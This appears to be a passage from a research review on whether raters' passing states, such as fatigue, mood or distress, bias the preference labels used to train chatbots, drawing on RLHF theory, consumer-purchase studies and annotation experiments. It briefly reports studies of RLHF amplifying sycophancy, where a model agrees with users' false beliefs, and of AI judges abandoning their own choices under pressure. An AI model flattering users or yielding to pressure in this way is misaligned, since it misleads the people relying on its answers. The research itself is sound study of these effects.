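It is hard to say which row is realistic, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. For a rough comparison, *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, treats 0.04 as a strong penalty, although rewards for correct mathematics are not on the same scale as rewards fitted to preferences. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a penalty of 0.001, the optimal policy effectively gives only one answer.

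The trained model's behavior also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with no penalty, a 51% majority among raters makes the ideal model give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor set by the reward. In the tired-rater example, a model that began by answering briefly 10% of the time would end up doing so about 50% of the time, and one that began at 1% would reach only about 8%. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, one response was often far more probable than the other, so equal starting odds may be unusual for individual pairs, though the odds between whole styles of answer, such as brief and full, may be less lopsided.

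These percentages describe an optimum that actual training may not reach. The best evidence that the mechanism works in practice comes from research on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under a strong penalty, training makes agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create that difference. By the same logic, a tired rater who compares two brief answers does not add to the bias towards brevity. When the penalty is weak, the average reward does not reliably predict the outcome, because a few responses with extremely high rewards can determine it.

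To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several responses to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This confirms that a bias in the reward can carry over into behaviour, but the experiment did not measure raters' states, and agreeing with a user's false belief is not projection bias.

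Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* for the earlier step, in which a habit among raters biases the reward. They suspected that raters prefer familiar-sounding text, and tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that had received the same rating for correctness. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, where typical means more probable according to a language model not yet trained on preferences. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another. (The paper calls this weight α, but it is unrelated to the projection parameter.) In theory, training then raises the starting probabilities to the power of 1 + weight/λ, which makes common answers even more common. *Verbalized Sampling* presents this as one reason why chatbots keep telling the same few jokes.

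### Whether large pools of raters average the bias away

Developers use many raters, and the effects of tiredness, hunger and cheerfulness nearly cancel out if raters' states are a fair sample of users' states and raters are about equally consistent in all of them. But adding raters does not make the sample fairer. More labels from the same workforce only make the tilt clearer, so a true share of 55.4% that is hard to tell from an even split with 100 labels is unmistakable with a million.

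Raters also share shifts, employers and deadlines, so their states are unlikely to be independent. In the model that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, correlation between raters leaves the average change, f × δ, unchanged but reduces the amount of independent information in the labels. They apply a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the team size and ρ is the correlation within a team. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation among real preference raters is unknown, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 to show how much even a modest value matters in large teams.

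A smaller effective sample makes an existing bias harder to find. With 1,000 independent raters judging a single pair, a change of 3 percentage points is nearly twice the standard error, so an audit would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. With an effective sample size of 48, the standard error is about 7 points, and an audit would probably miss the change.

Correlation can cause errors even in the favourable case, where raters' states are centred on those of users, because five teams of 200 can all happen to be in a busy month. In a pair that should split evenly, an error of 7 points produces a reward gap of about 0.28, which is larger than in the tired-rater example. The error would tend to recur in every pair that compares a brief answer with a full one. Hiring more people into the same five teams would hardly help, because under the formula the effective number of raters could never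 exceed 50. Adding teams that work under different conditions would help a great deal.

The finished dataset may contain no sign of the bias. Xing shows that if raters have a consistent leaning, such as a liking for concise answers, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their labels perfectly and will include the leaning in the reward. More generally, Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the same choices if we assume suitable leanings, so more labels of the same kind cannot separate the rewards from the leanings.

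If a single reward explains people's preferences, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must add up to zero. Pooling raters in different states can make the sum differ slightly from zero. Xing found loops with nonzero sums, beyond what chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. But uneven attention also produces such loops, so we can't infer the cause from them.

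A large workforce spread over many employers and time zones probably comes closer to the users' mix of states than a single team on a night shift. How close it needs to be depends on the penalty λ. If 55% of the labels in the example came from tired raters instead of 80%, brief answers would win only 50.9% of comparisons, but at λ = 0.1 the trained model would still give brief answers 59% of the time.

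## What purchases and other real decisions show about the bias

The mug and counting experiments offered participants a few dollars at most. Economists have also looked for projection bias in decisions that cost people thousands of dollars and last for years. In most of these studies, the state is the weather or air pollution, which changes from day to day for reasons unrelated to the buyer.

A convertible is more fun in the sun, so sunshine counts as a state under the 2003 definition. Americans keep a car for just over five years on average, so the week of purchase is about one in 260, and that week's weather should hardly affect an unbiased buyer's decision. A buyer with an α of 0.4 gives today's weather 40% of the weight when predicting how much she will enjoy the car in each later week. Unusually warm days should therefore noticeably increase convertible sales if buyers project, and have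 almost no effect if they don't.

### Convertibles, snow and black paint

In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012) tested for projection bias using more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles between 2001 and 2008, from about a fifth of all new-car dealerships in the United States. Convertibles sell best in spring, which is sensible because a spring buyer has the whole summer ahead. To remove such seasonal patterns, the researchers compared each local market with itself at the same time of year in other years, looking at whether, say, the second week of November in Chicago was warmer than usual for that week.

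| Type of vehicle | Usual share of sales | Weather in the week of sale | Change in share, points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 2.6% | 20°F warmer than normal | +0.22 | +8.5% |
| Convertible | 2.6% | Clear sky instead of full cloud | +0.17 | +6.6% |
| Four-wheel drive | 33.5% | 20°F colder than normal | +1.0 | +3% |
| Four-wheel drive | 33.5% | About 10 inches of snow | +2 over two to three weeks | +6% |
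| Black | 12.6% | 20°F warmer than normal | −0.26 | −2.1% |
| Black | 12.6% | Clear sky instead of full cloud | −0.71 | −5.6% |

Weekly temperatures in Chicago differ from normal by at most about 20°F. The 2015 journal article that grew out of this working paper reports the effect of a more common difference, with 2.7% more convertibles sold on a day 10°F warmer than normal. The table includes black cars because they get very hot when parked in the sun.

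Warm weather affects convertible sales where it changes how pleasant the car would be to drive. Sales were higher in unusually warm weeks in Chicago, but not in Miami, where it is nearly always warm enough to put the roof down. Across the country, this effect disappeared once the normal daily high was above about 80°F. Warm weeks also raised sales in the last quarter of the year, even though someone who buys a convertible in November has months of winter ahead.

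To judge the size of the effect, Busse and colleagues estimated what price change would move sales by 8.5%. For a $40,000 convertible, it was between $567 and $1,133, depending on how sensitive buyers are to price. Few people would pay that much for one warm week with the roof down, especially as they could rent a convertible instead.

### Waiting for the sun, or learning from it

Someone who has already decided to buy a convertible this month might go to the dealer on the first nice day. The weather would then change only the date of the sale, and a warm week would reduce sales in the weeks after it. Busse and colleagues tested for this by adding the weather of the previous twelve weeks to their analysis. Earlier warmth did not reduce current sales of convertibles. For four-wheel drives, about 47% of the increase after snow seems to be sales that would otherwise have happened in later weeks,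 which leaves roughly 1.3 of the original 2.4 percentage points.

The four-wheel-drive result has another weakness. Dealers sell fewer four-wheel drives during and after a snowstorm, and these vehicles make up a larger share of sales only because sales of other vehicles fall further. The larger share may therefore partly reflect who is willing to go out in the snow to buy a car. The evidence from convertibles is better because the number sold rises in warm weeks.

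Two results count against the idea that cold, unpleasant test drives explain the pattern. Extra warmth increased convertible sales even where the normal high was between 60 and 80°F, when a test drive is comfortable anyway. Cloud reduced sales in every season, and most of all from July to September, when a customer could easily have driven with the roof down under a grey sky.

A subtler possibility is that buyers learn something true about their tastes. For example, a customer might discover on a hot afternoon how much she likes driving in the open air. People who already own a convertible should have less to learn, so Busse and colleagues looked at customers who traded one in. About a quarter of them bought another, and a temperature 20°F higher raised that share by 1.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 4.8%, though with a much wider margin of error than in the full data. Customers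 who traded in a four-wheel drive also responded to cold and snow. Busse and colleagues add that learning is hard to distinguish from projection bias if people who have lived through dozens of summers still need a hot day to find out what they like about summer.

The share of non-convertibles selling for more than $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000 did not change detectably with the temperature. This is evidence against the idea that sunshine helps sell convertibles just because they are expensive and sunshine puts people in a mood to spend. That mood would help sales of other expensive cars too.

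If the weather leads buyers into mistakes, some of them should want to undo the purchase. Convertibles bought in a week 20°F warmer than normal were 0.34 percentage points more likely to reappear in the dealers' records within two years, compared with a base rate of 7.3%. The estimates for one and three years were also positive but not statistically significant. The evidence of early resale was more consistent for four-wheel drives bought in unusually cold weeks. None of this is strong evidence of regret, but these data could hardly have provided it, because they cover about one dealership in five and no private sales, and an owner who regrets a new convertible may keep it rather than sell at a loss.

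### Attention as a rival explanation

The 2015 article concludes that no rational explanation fully accounts for the results, but that two psychological ones, projection bias and salience, do fit. Salience is the tendency of striking features to attract attention and so get too much weight in a decision. On a sunny day, a buyer with projection bias thinks about January and wrongly imagines that she will want an open car then. A buyer swayed by salience may know what January is like but doesn't think about it. Both buy the convertible, and the dealer records only the sale, so the record doesn't show which bias was responsible.

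A third mistake could produce the same purchases: the buyer might judge her future tastes correctly but expect too many warm days. Busse and colleagues can't separate this from projection bias either, but they think it unlikely because people have long experience of their local weather. They cite a study in which students at Brown University estimated the usual temperatures in Providence reasonably well.

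Present bias is easier to rule out with house purchases, because the buyer has to wait to move in. In the same working paper, Busse and colleagues analysed about four million homes that sold at least twice between 1998 and 2008, comparing each sale with other sales of the same house and with other houses sold in that county that month. Homes with swimming pools sold for 0.22% more than expected if they went under contract in June, July or August, and for 0.18% less if they did so in December, January or February. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is worth about $1,600 on the average house with a pool. Someone who signs a contract in August typically moves in around October, when the swimming season is over, so impatience to swim does not easily explain the higher summer price.

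Central air conditioning was also worth more in summer, though the effect was smaller. The value of fireplaces and large gardens did not clearly vary by season, perhaps because people enjoy them for more of the year. The value of additional bedrooms and bathrooms did not either, as one would expect.

The housing evidence is weaker than the car evidence. The records gave only the closing date, so Busse and colleagues assumed that buyers had decided two months earlier. They based this on a Chicago sample in which the gap averaged 52 days. Because these dates were rough, they had to rely mainly on ordinary seasons instead of unusual weather. Comparing sales of the same house removes differences between houses, but summer buyers may still differ from winter buyers, for instance in whether they have children who swim. Salience also remains a possible explanation, as it does for cars, because a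 pool is more noticeable in August than under a cover in January. The sales records can't show whether buyers regretted paying for a pool.

### Air conditioners and dryers

What buyers look at before they buy could help separate the two explanations. *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables* (Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024) uses the browsing histories of 112,428 visitors to an Italian online retailer between June and mid-October 2018. These visitors bought 2,250 air conditioners and 3,424 clothes dryers. The relevant states are temperature and wind, because laundry dries faster outdoors on a hot or windy day.

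The study could follow the same shopper from one day to the next. Among people who looked at air conditioners, one extra degree Celsius raised the chance of buying one that day by about 6%. Among those who looked at dryers, it lowered the chance of buying one by about 3%. Wind reduced purchases of dryers but had no effect on purchases of air conditioners, and temperature had no effect on sales of refrigerators, dishwashers or washing machines. This pattern would be hard to explain by people staying indoors to shop on hot days, or by heat making them think less clearly.

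Bonan and colleagues also checked whether buyers had an urgent need. Most air conditioners require installation, which may take weeks, while portable units work as soon as they arrive. Heat increased sales of both by similar amounts, which suggests that urgent need does not explain the purchases. Shoppers were not chasing discounts either, since prices rose by about €4 per degree for the 22 models with daily prices from 2018.

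Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The first is that hot days merely brought sales forward. The analysis found no sign of this, but it looked back only 15 days, so it could not detect a purchase that would otherwise have happened the following summer. The second is that people buy on hot days because they learn how useful cooling is. If so, the effect should be weaker in regions where many homes already have it. Bonan and colleagues reject this explanation because the effect was still significant in the regions with the most air conditioners. However, it was smaller there than in the regions with the fewest, so learning may explain part of the effect.

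Bonan and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, mainly because of how people shopped. For each extra degree, buyers of air conditioners took about 0.3 days less between first visiting the site and buying, from an average of 3.4 days, while buyers of dryers took longer. Heat also shifted purchases towards the least efficient air conditioners. Bonan and colleagues argue that shoppers focus so much on cooling power on a hot day that they neglect running costs. Someone who merely expected more hot days should care more about running costs, so the shift counts against mistaken beliefs about the weather, but less clearly against projection bias. Following a theory published by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer in 2022, they treat projection bias as one effect of salience, so their conclusion partly reclassifies the error rather than replacing it.

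American data show the opposite pattern for efficiency. He, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The weather affects air conditioner purchases to fill the energy efficiency gap*, studied transactions from 2006 to 2019 and found that buyers were more likely to choose a model with the Energy Star efficiency label after a week that was hotter or colder than 20–22°C. Bonan and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the American purchases took place in physical shops and about three quarters of them were Energy Star models anyway. The efficiency result alone is not a sound basis for deciding between salience and projection. The Italian retailer supplied no data on returns, so there is no evidence on whether its customers regretted their purchases.

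### Insurance bought in smog

Reversals are easier to observe when changing one's mind is free. In *Something in the Air*, Chang, Huang and Wang (2018) studied health insurance in China, where buyers had a cooling-off period with free cancellation. The state is the day's air pollution, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it raised the number of contracts sold that day by 7.2%. If pollution then fell one standard deviation below its order-day level, the probability of cancelling rose by 4.0%.

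The cancellations are more informative than the sales. A buyer who already planned to take out insurance, and let the smog decide the date, would have no reason to cancel when the air cleared. Someone who had learned a lasting fact about pollution and health would not forget it within days, although a few clean days might reasonably make her less worried. Chang and colleagues found most support for projection bias and salience, and the cancellations fit both. A buyer may overestimate during smog how much she will value cover in clean air, or she may stop thinking about her lungs once the air clears.

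Later evidence is more mixed. CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?* summarises a study of nearly two million policies in almost 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. Pollution was again associated with purchases of supplementary health insurance. For critical illness policies, it changed when people bought but not how many policies they bought in total. This is the clearest null result in the field evidence, and it means a rise in sales on a smoggy day need not involve a mistake.

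That study also rejects projection bias as the cause, on less convincing grounds. It surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no sign that those living with heavy pollution expected more of it in future. But the survey asked people to predict air quality, whereas projection bias is a mistake in predicting one's own tastes. A woman with a sore throat may know that the smog will lift in a few days and still misjudge how much she will care about insurance then. The study instead attributes the purchases to attention, because media coverage of pollution's harms best explained when people bought.

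Public information about pollution also seems to affect insurance purchases. In *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, Chen, Yuan and Zhang studied the gradual introduction of real-time pollution monitoring across China. They used independent satellite measurements to compare equally polluted air with and without public figures. Once the figures were public, higher pollution made people significantly more likely to buy private health insurance. If the discomfort of breathing bad air were the only cause, publishing the figures should have made little difference. People may have learned about a real risk, or the figures may have kept it on their minds, so learning and salience both remain serious alternatives to projection bias as explanations for these purchases.

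### Choosing a college and booking an outdoor film

Researchers have also linked the weather to decisions about education and entertainment. Bonan and colleagues list Simonsohn's *Weather To Go To College* (2010) and Buchheim and Kolaska's *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets* (2017) among the studies that found that daily conditions affect choices. They cite the decision Simonsohn studied as an example of a life choice with long-lasting consequences.

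The two decisions differ in how much people can reasonably infer from today's weather. Enrolling at a college commits a student for years, and one day's weather contains almost no information about those years, so learning about future weather is a poor explanation for any effect. Today's sunshine is a fair forecast for an outdoor film two days away, so booking in good weather suggests a bias only if the screening is too far off for today's weather to be informative, or if the analysis takes the forecast into account. Even when learning about future weather is ruled out, salience is as good an explanation as projection for both decisions, because a sunny day can bring outdoor pleasures to mind without changing anyone's prediction of how much they will enjoy them.

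### What carries over to raters

The direction of the error carries over to raters better than its size does. People choosing for later tend to favor what suits them now, even with thousands of dollars at stake. Experience does not seem to prevent this. Most American car buyers have lived through many winters, and previous convertible owners have driven a convertible in winter. A tired rater has likewise been rested many times, but that is weak reason to assume she can accurately judge what a rested reader wants.

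The size is another matter, because a change in sales does not reveal α. Suppose that purchases follow the same kind of rule as preference labels, and let Δu be the value of a convertible minus that of an ordinary car. If the weather at purchase is warm instead of normal, the log-odds of choosing the convertible change by

αβ[Δu(warm) − Δu(normal)].

Sales figures alone aren't enough to distinguish a strong bias about something that matters little from a weak bias about something that matters a lot. This is an inference from the formulas used earlier, not a result from the car study. An increase in the share of convertibles from 2.6% to 2.82% raises the log-odds by about 0.083. An α of 0.4 would produce that change if β times the bracket were 0.21, and so would an α of 0.1 if it were 0.83. Researchers have had to model tastes explicitly to estimate α itself, as they have for catalogue orders,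 gym attendance and paid effort.

Training with a weak penalty could enlarge even a shift of 0.083. But that figure comes from car purchases in exceptional weather, and we shouldn't expect a rater's tiredness to have an effect of the same size.

The difference in stakes also makes it harder to apply these numbers to raters. A car buyer who chooses wrong pays for the mistake and finds out in January, while a rater loses nothing by giving a wrong label and will probably never hear from the person who reads the answer. Raters might therefore take less care and project more. However, extra care may not help much, since paying students for accurate guesses in the mug experiment did not significantly improve their guesses. The field studies did not vary the stakes.

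The rival explanations also apply to preference labels. A rater who has read forty long answers may have learned how tedious they are, in which case her later labels are better informed than her earlier ones. Or she may notice an answer's length first when she is tired. This salience could distort even a choice for her own immediate use, which projection bias can't affect, and an adjustment based on α would not be designed to remove it.

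## Whether raters' states change the labels used to train AI

No published experiment appears to have tested preference labels directly for projection bias. That would require raters in a known state, clear instructions about which users' preferences to predict, and a record of what those users chose in their own state. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment met these requirements, but its participants predicted how many grids other people would count rather than giving preference labels. Studies of labelling mostly test whether people repeat their own judgements and whether they get worse over time. The results are relevant to whether raters' states matter, but unstable labels don't necessarily mean that raters mispredicted what users want.

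### Asking the same person twice

The repeat test closest to chatbot training comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose the one they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

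Researchers have also collected repeat labels for other kinds of judgments. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people marked posts as hateful or not, then did so again two to eight weeks later. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked uses of antithesis in research papers as annoying or not, with hidden repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were.

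| Study | Judgement | Repeats that matched |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred answer | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Hateful or not | 74.5% |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Annoying or not | 61 of 80 (76%) and 67 of 80 (84%) |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Overall similarity, out of five | 16 of 24 (67%) |

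The percentages are only roughly comparable, because two answers are more likely to match by chance on a two-point scale than on a five-point one. The similarity ratings changed by just a third of a point on average.

Random error alone could explain the 68%. If people had a fixed favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, they would make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A real effect of state would also be hard to see in this figure. In the example in Section 3, replacing a rested rater with a tired one changed the log-odds by 0.8. With a change of that size, someone might pick the favourite 86% of the time in one state and 73% in the other, but their choices in the two states would still match about 66% of the time. 75 comparisons are too few to distinguish 66% from 68%. A count of matches also ignores the direction of each change, so it can miss a state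 that always shifts choices in the same direction.

Abercrombie and colleagues found no further decline in consistency as the gap between sessions grew, though they had few data points. A steady change in people's views should have produced more mismatches after eight weeks than after two, so lapses or passing states seem more likely. The antithesis study provides weak evidence that a passing state can shift labels in one direction. In one group of papers, one annotator marked 5.6% of the items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. A bad mood could have caused the increase, but so could the researchers' analysis of the first batch, which they did before the second and which might have changed what the annotator noticed.

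Even a proven effect of mood would not be enough to show projection bias here, because the participants reported their own reactions and did not predict their future reactions or other people's.

### Tired raters and long campaigns

Fatigue is easiest to study when labels have right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into categories such as cat and truck. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first half of the session and the second. Nine of them passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for a stretch and then recovered.

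The task was short and easy, with an average accuracy of 94.9%, so harder work may produce larger changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image labelling, notes that workers' accuracy depends on how long they have gone without a rest. But accuracy is a poor measure of preference, because a tired worker may still recognise every cat in a set of images while strongly preferring the shorter of two explanations.

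Sentiment labels involve more judgement. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 Setswana tweets, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

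We would expect this if judgements depended on temporary conditions that the students shared, but there are other explanations. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from one another, but near-perfect agreement within a minute could mean that they sometimes sat together and talked. The later batches were also more spread out in time and overlapped with tests and deadlines, so we can't separate the effect of the time between labels from that of term pressure. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests carelessness more than a change of taste.

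In *SCOOTER* (2025), online participants rated real and altered images. Their ratings were mostly consistent whether they started in the early morning or late at night, although one of the six experiments varied more. Different people took part at different hours, so the result is weak evidence of how one person's ratings change over a day.

Researchers could ask raters whether they were tired. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of stories. Afterwards, three reported fatigue. One of them thought it would have changed their judgements, and the other two said "maybe". These answers are weak evidence in either direction, because in the 2003 model people don't notice their own projection bias as it happens.

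### When mood changes before the judgement

Some raters think their mood affects their labels. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that on some days they are irritated by how sensitive everyone is, and so mark a post as not hate speech. Researchers rarely check such accounts. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators disagree, lists mood among the influences that may be impossible to measure reliably.

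The closest thing to an experiment on labels is *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels* (Shen, Lapedriza and Picard, 2019), in which crowd workers rated faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The workers saw the same neutral face after a run of two to four happy faces or after a run of sad or angry ones. Depending on the length of the run, 50 to 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and 31 to 43% got a lower one. No individual face showed a statistically significant difference, with about ten ratings in each condition.

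Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that used music to put people in a depressed or elated mood. People who felt more depressed saw more sadness in faces. This is the most direct evidence here that mood can change judgement, because the experimenters created the mood themselves. However, reading someone's expression differs from predicting what they would like. A gloomy rater who mistakes a neutral face for a sad one might still know which answer that person would prefer.

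### Choices that raters fail to recognise

Raters' explanations are an unreliable guide to what influenced them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for a reason. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, was presented as their choice, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

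Psychologists first found choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped, in experiments with photographs of faces. Wu's participants raised few objections at the time, but some may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them, in a questionnaire or otherwise.

Choice blindness is not evidence of projection bias. Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, so the original labels could all have been sound, and the experiment neither varied anyone's state nor asked about future tastes. It does cast doubt on using raters' explanations to detect the bias. A tired rater who chose the short answer might sincerely explain that it was clearer, and a developer reading her explanation would not learn that she was tired.

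### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Wu argues that raters form preferences as they answer rather than recalling stable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues go further, arguing that many labels may reflect no real preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report. One rater scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Because the researchers selected these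 cases for their large differences, the cases can't be used to estimate how common such inconsistency is. In a broader set of 683 near-identical pairs from PRISM, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

If a rater has no view about a greeting in any state, they have no true taste that a forecast could get wrong. The function u(c, s) has no definite value, and α is meaningless for that comparison. Correcting the label for projection bias would adjust a number that doesn't measure the rater's taste.

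The objection is weaker for constructed preferences. A rater in PRISM gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If irritability makes evasiveness more noticeable, the rater has a state-dependent taste, which other people could predict well or badly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. The counting experiment also suggests that people can predict preferences that weren't settled in advance. Few of its workers can have had a long-held view about counting symbols for a bonus, yet predictors in the same state guessed their average willingness almost exactly.

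Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and content of the prompts. One rater gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Such wording effects make it harder to identify a rater's true taste, because a rater in the same mood could answer differently when the question is reworded.

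### Raters in distress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters' states might affect a chatbot because raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate it without conditions, mirror it and stay with it before offering advice. The strain might come from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive material, or from comparing answers to prompts about self-harm and abuse. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has established how often preference raters work under similar conditions.

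Most of the hypothesis's five predictions contrast it with the simpler explanation that developers trained their models to be generally warm and agreeable.

| Where to look | If distressed raters shaped the model | If training favoured general warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels over time | Liking for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content | Preferences stay stable |
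| Types of prompt | The style is strongest on trauma and loneliness, weakest on neutral questions | Warmth rises evenly |
| Models from different workforces | They differ most on emotional prompts and converge on neutral ones | Not stated |
| Replies to people in distress | Much more validation than redirection to advice or resources | A balance of the two |
| Prompts between support and refusal | Supportive engagement | More refusals, in stock phrases |

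Only the prediction about how labels change over time concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other predictions concern the behaviour of finished models, which could also differ because of deliberate design, other training data or a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and rating instructions. It would also lose support if individual raters showed no drift within a session, or if ordinary operational changes explained the drift.

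Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet, but they plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, from three stages of its training and compare the replies. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that raters' distress caused any difference in the replies.

Even if all five predictions were confirmed, the role of projection bias would remain uncertain. The hypothesis relies partly on the theory that people treat their own feelings as information about whatever they are judging, which is closer to attribution bias. Under the formula for interpersonal projection, the error disappears when rater and user are in the same state. A distressed rater may judge well what a distressed user wants to hear at that moment, just as owning a mug seemed to help agents imagine what owners would accept, though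 the user might not endorse the answer on reflection. The evidence for projection would be clearer if distressed raters chose heavy reassurance for calm users who don't want it.

### Labels from AI judges

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say AI models are taking over a growing share of preference labelling, though they give no percentage. For example, Tülu 3's developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate newly generated pairs of responses. Although an AI judge doesn't get tired or hungry, it may have learned from people who were.

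AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 text-labelling studies. In the seven where people agreed most, the average reliability coefficient was 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 between recent models and people. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people. Agreement between models and people, like agreement among people, can't rule out a shared bias.

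AI judges do worse at predicting personal tastes. When the chatbot in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ordinary instructions about using personal information, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. Across the study, AI judges and existing reward models chose personalised answers considerably more often than the users did, even with access to the same personal information. On pairs where participants had a clear preference, a standard AI judge predicted it only 59.6% of the time. The judges' tendency to favour personalised answers is, like interpersonal projection, a systematic error about other people's tastes, but nothing suggests that a temporary state of the judge causes it.

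AI judges may also make human reactions look more uniform than they are. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that anger and disgust consistently lowered AI models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, but did not consistently raise or lower human annotators' ratings. For anger, the annotators' average shifts ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6. A developer who used an AI judge to simulate angry users might therefore get a clear answer that few real users share.

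Using several AI judges may not help much, because they tend to agree with one another. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict in 82% of comparisons, while human annotators did so in 44%. Much of the human disagreement involved ties, and contradictions were uncommon in both groups. Still, if two judges share a bias, adding the second does little to reveal or cancel it.

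The text that precedes an AI judge's answer may be its closest equivalent to a passing state. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six did so in 4 to 33% of trials. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the thirteen models given this version gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A developer can avoid this by starting every comparison with a fresh context, which is much easier than making sure a human rater is rested.

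None of these studies tested whether AI judges reproduce human projection errors. Researchers could test this by having a judge predict which answers tired users prefer and comparing its predictions with those users' choices. A judge could understate the difference between tired and rested users because its training labels understated it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that one model could then pass this bias to another without a human rater, which would make its origin harder to trace.

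## Estimating the bias from choices

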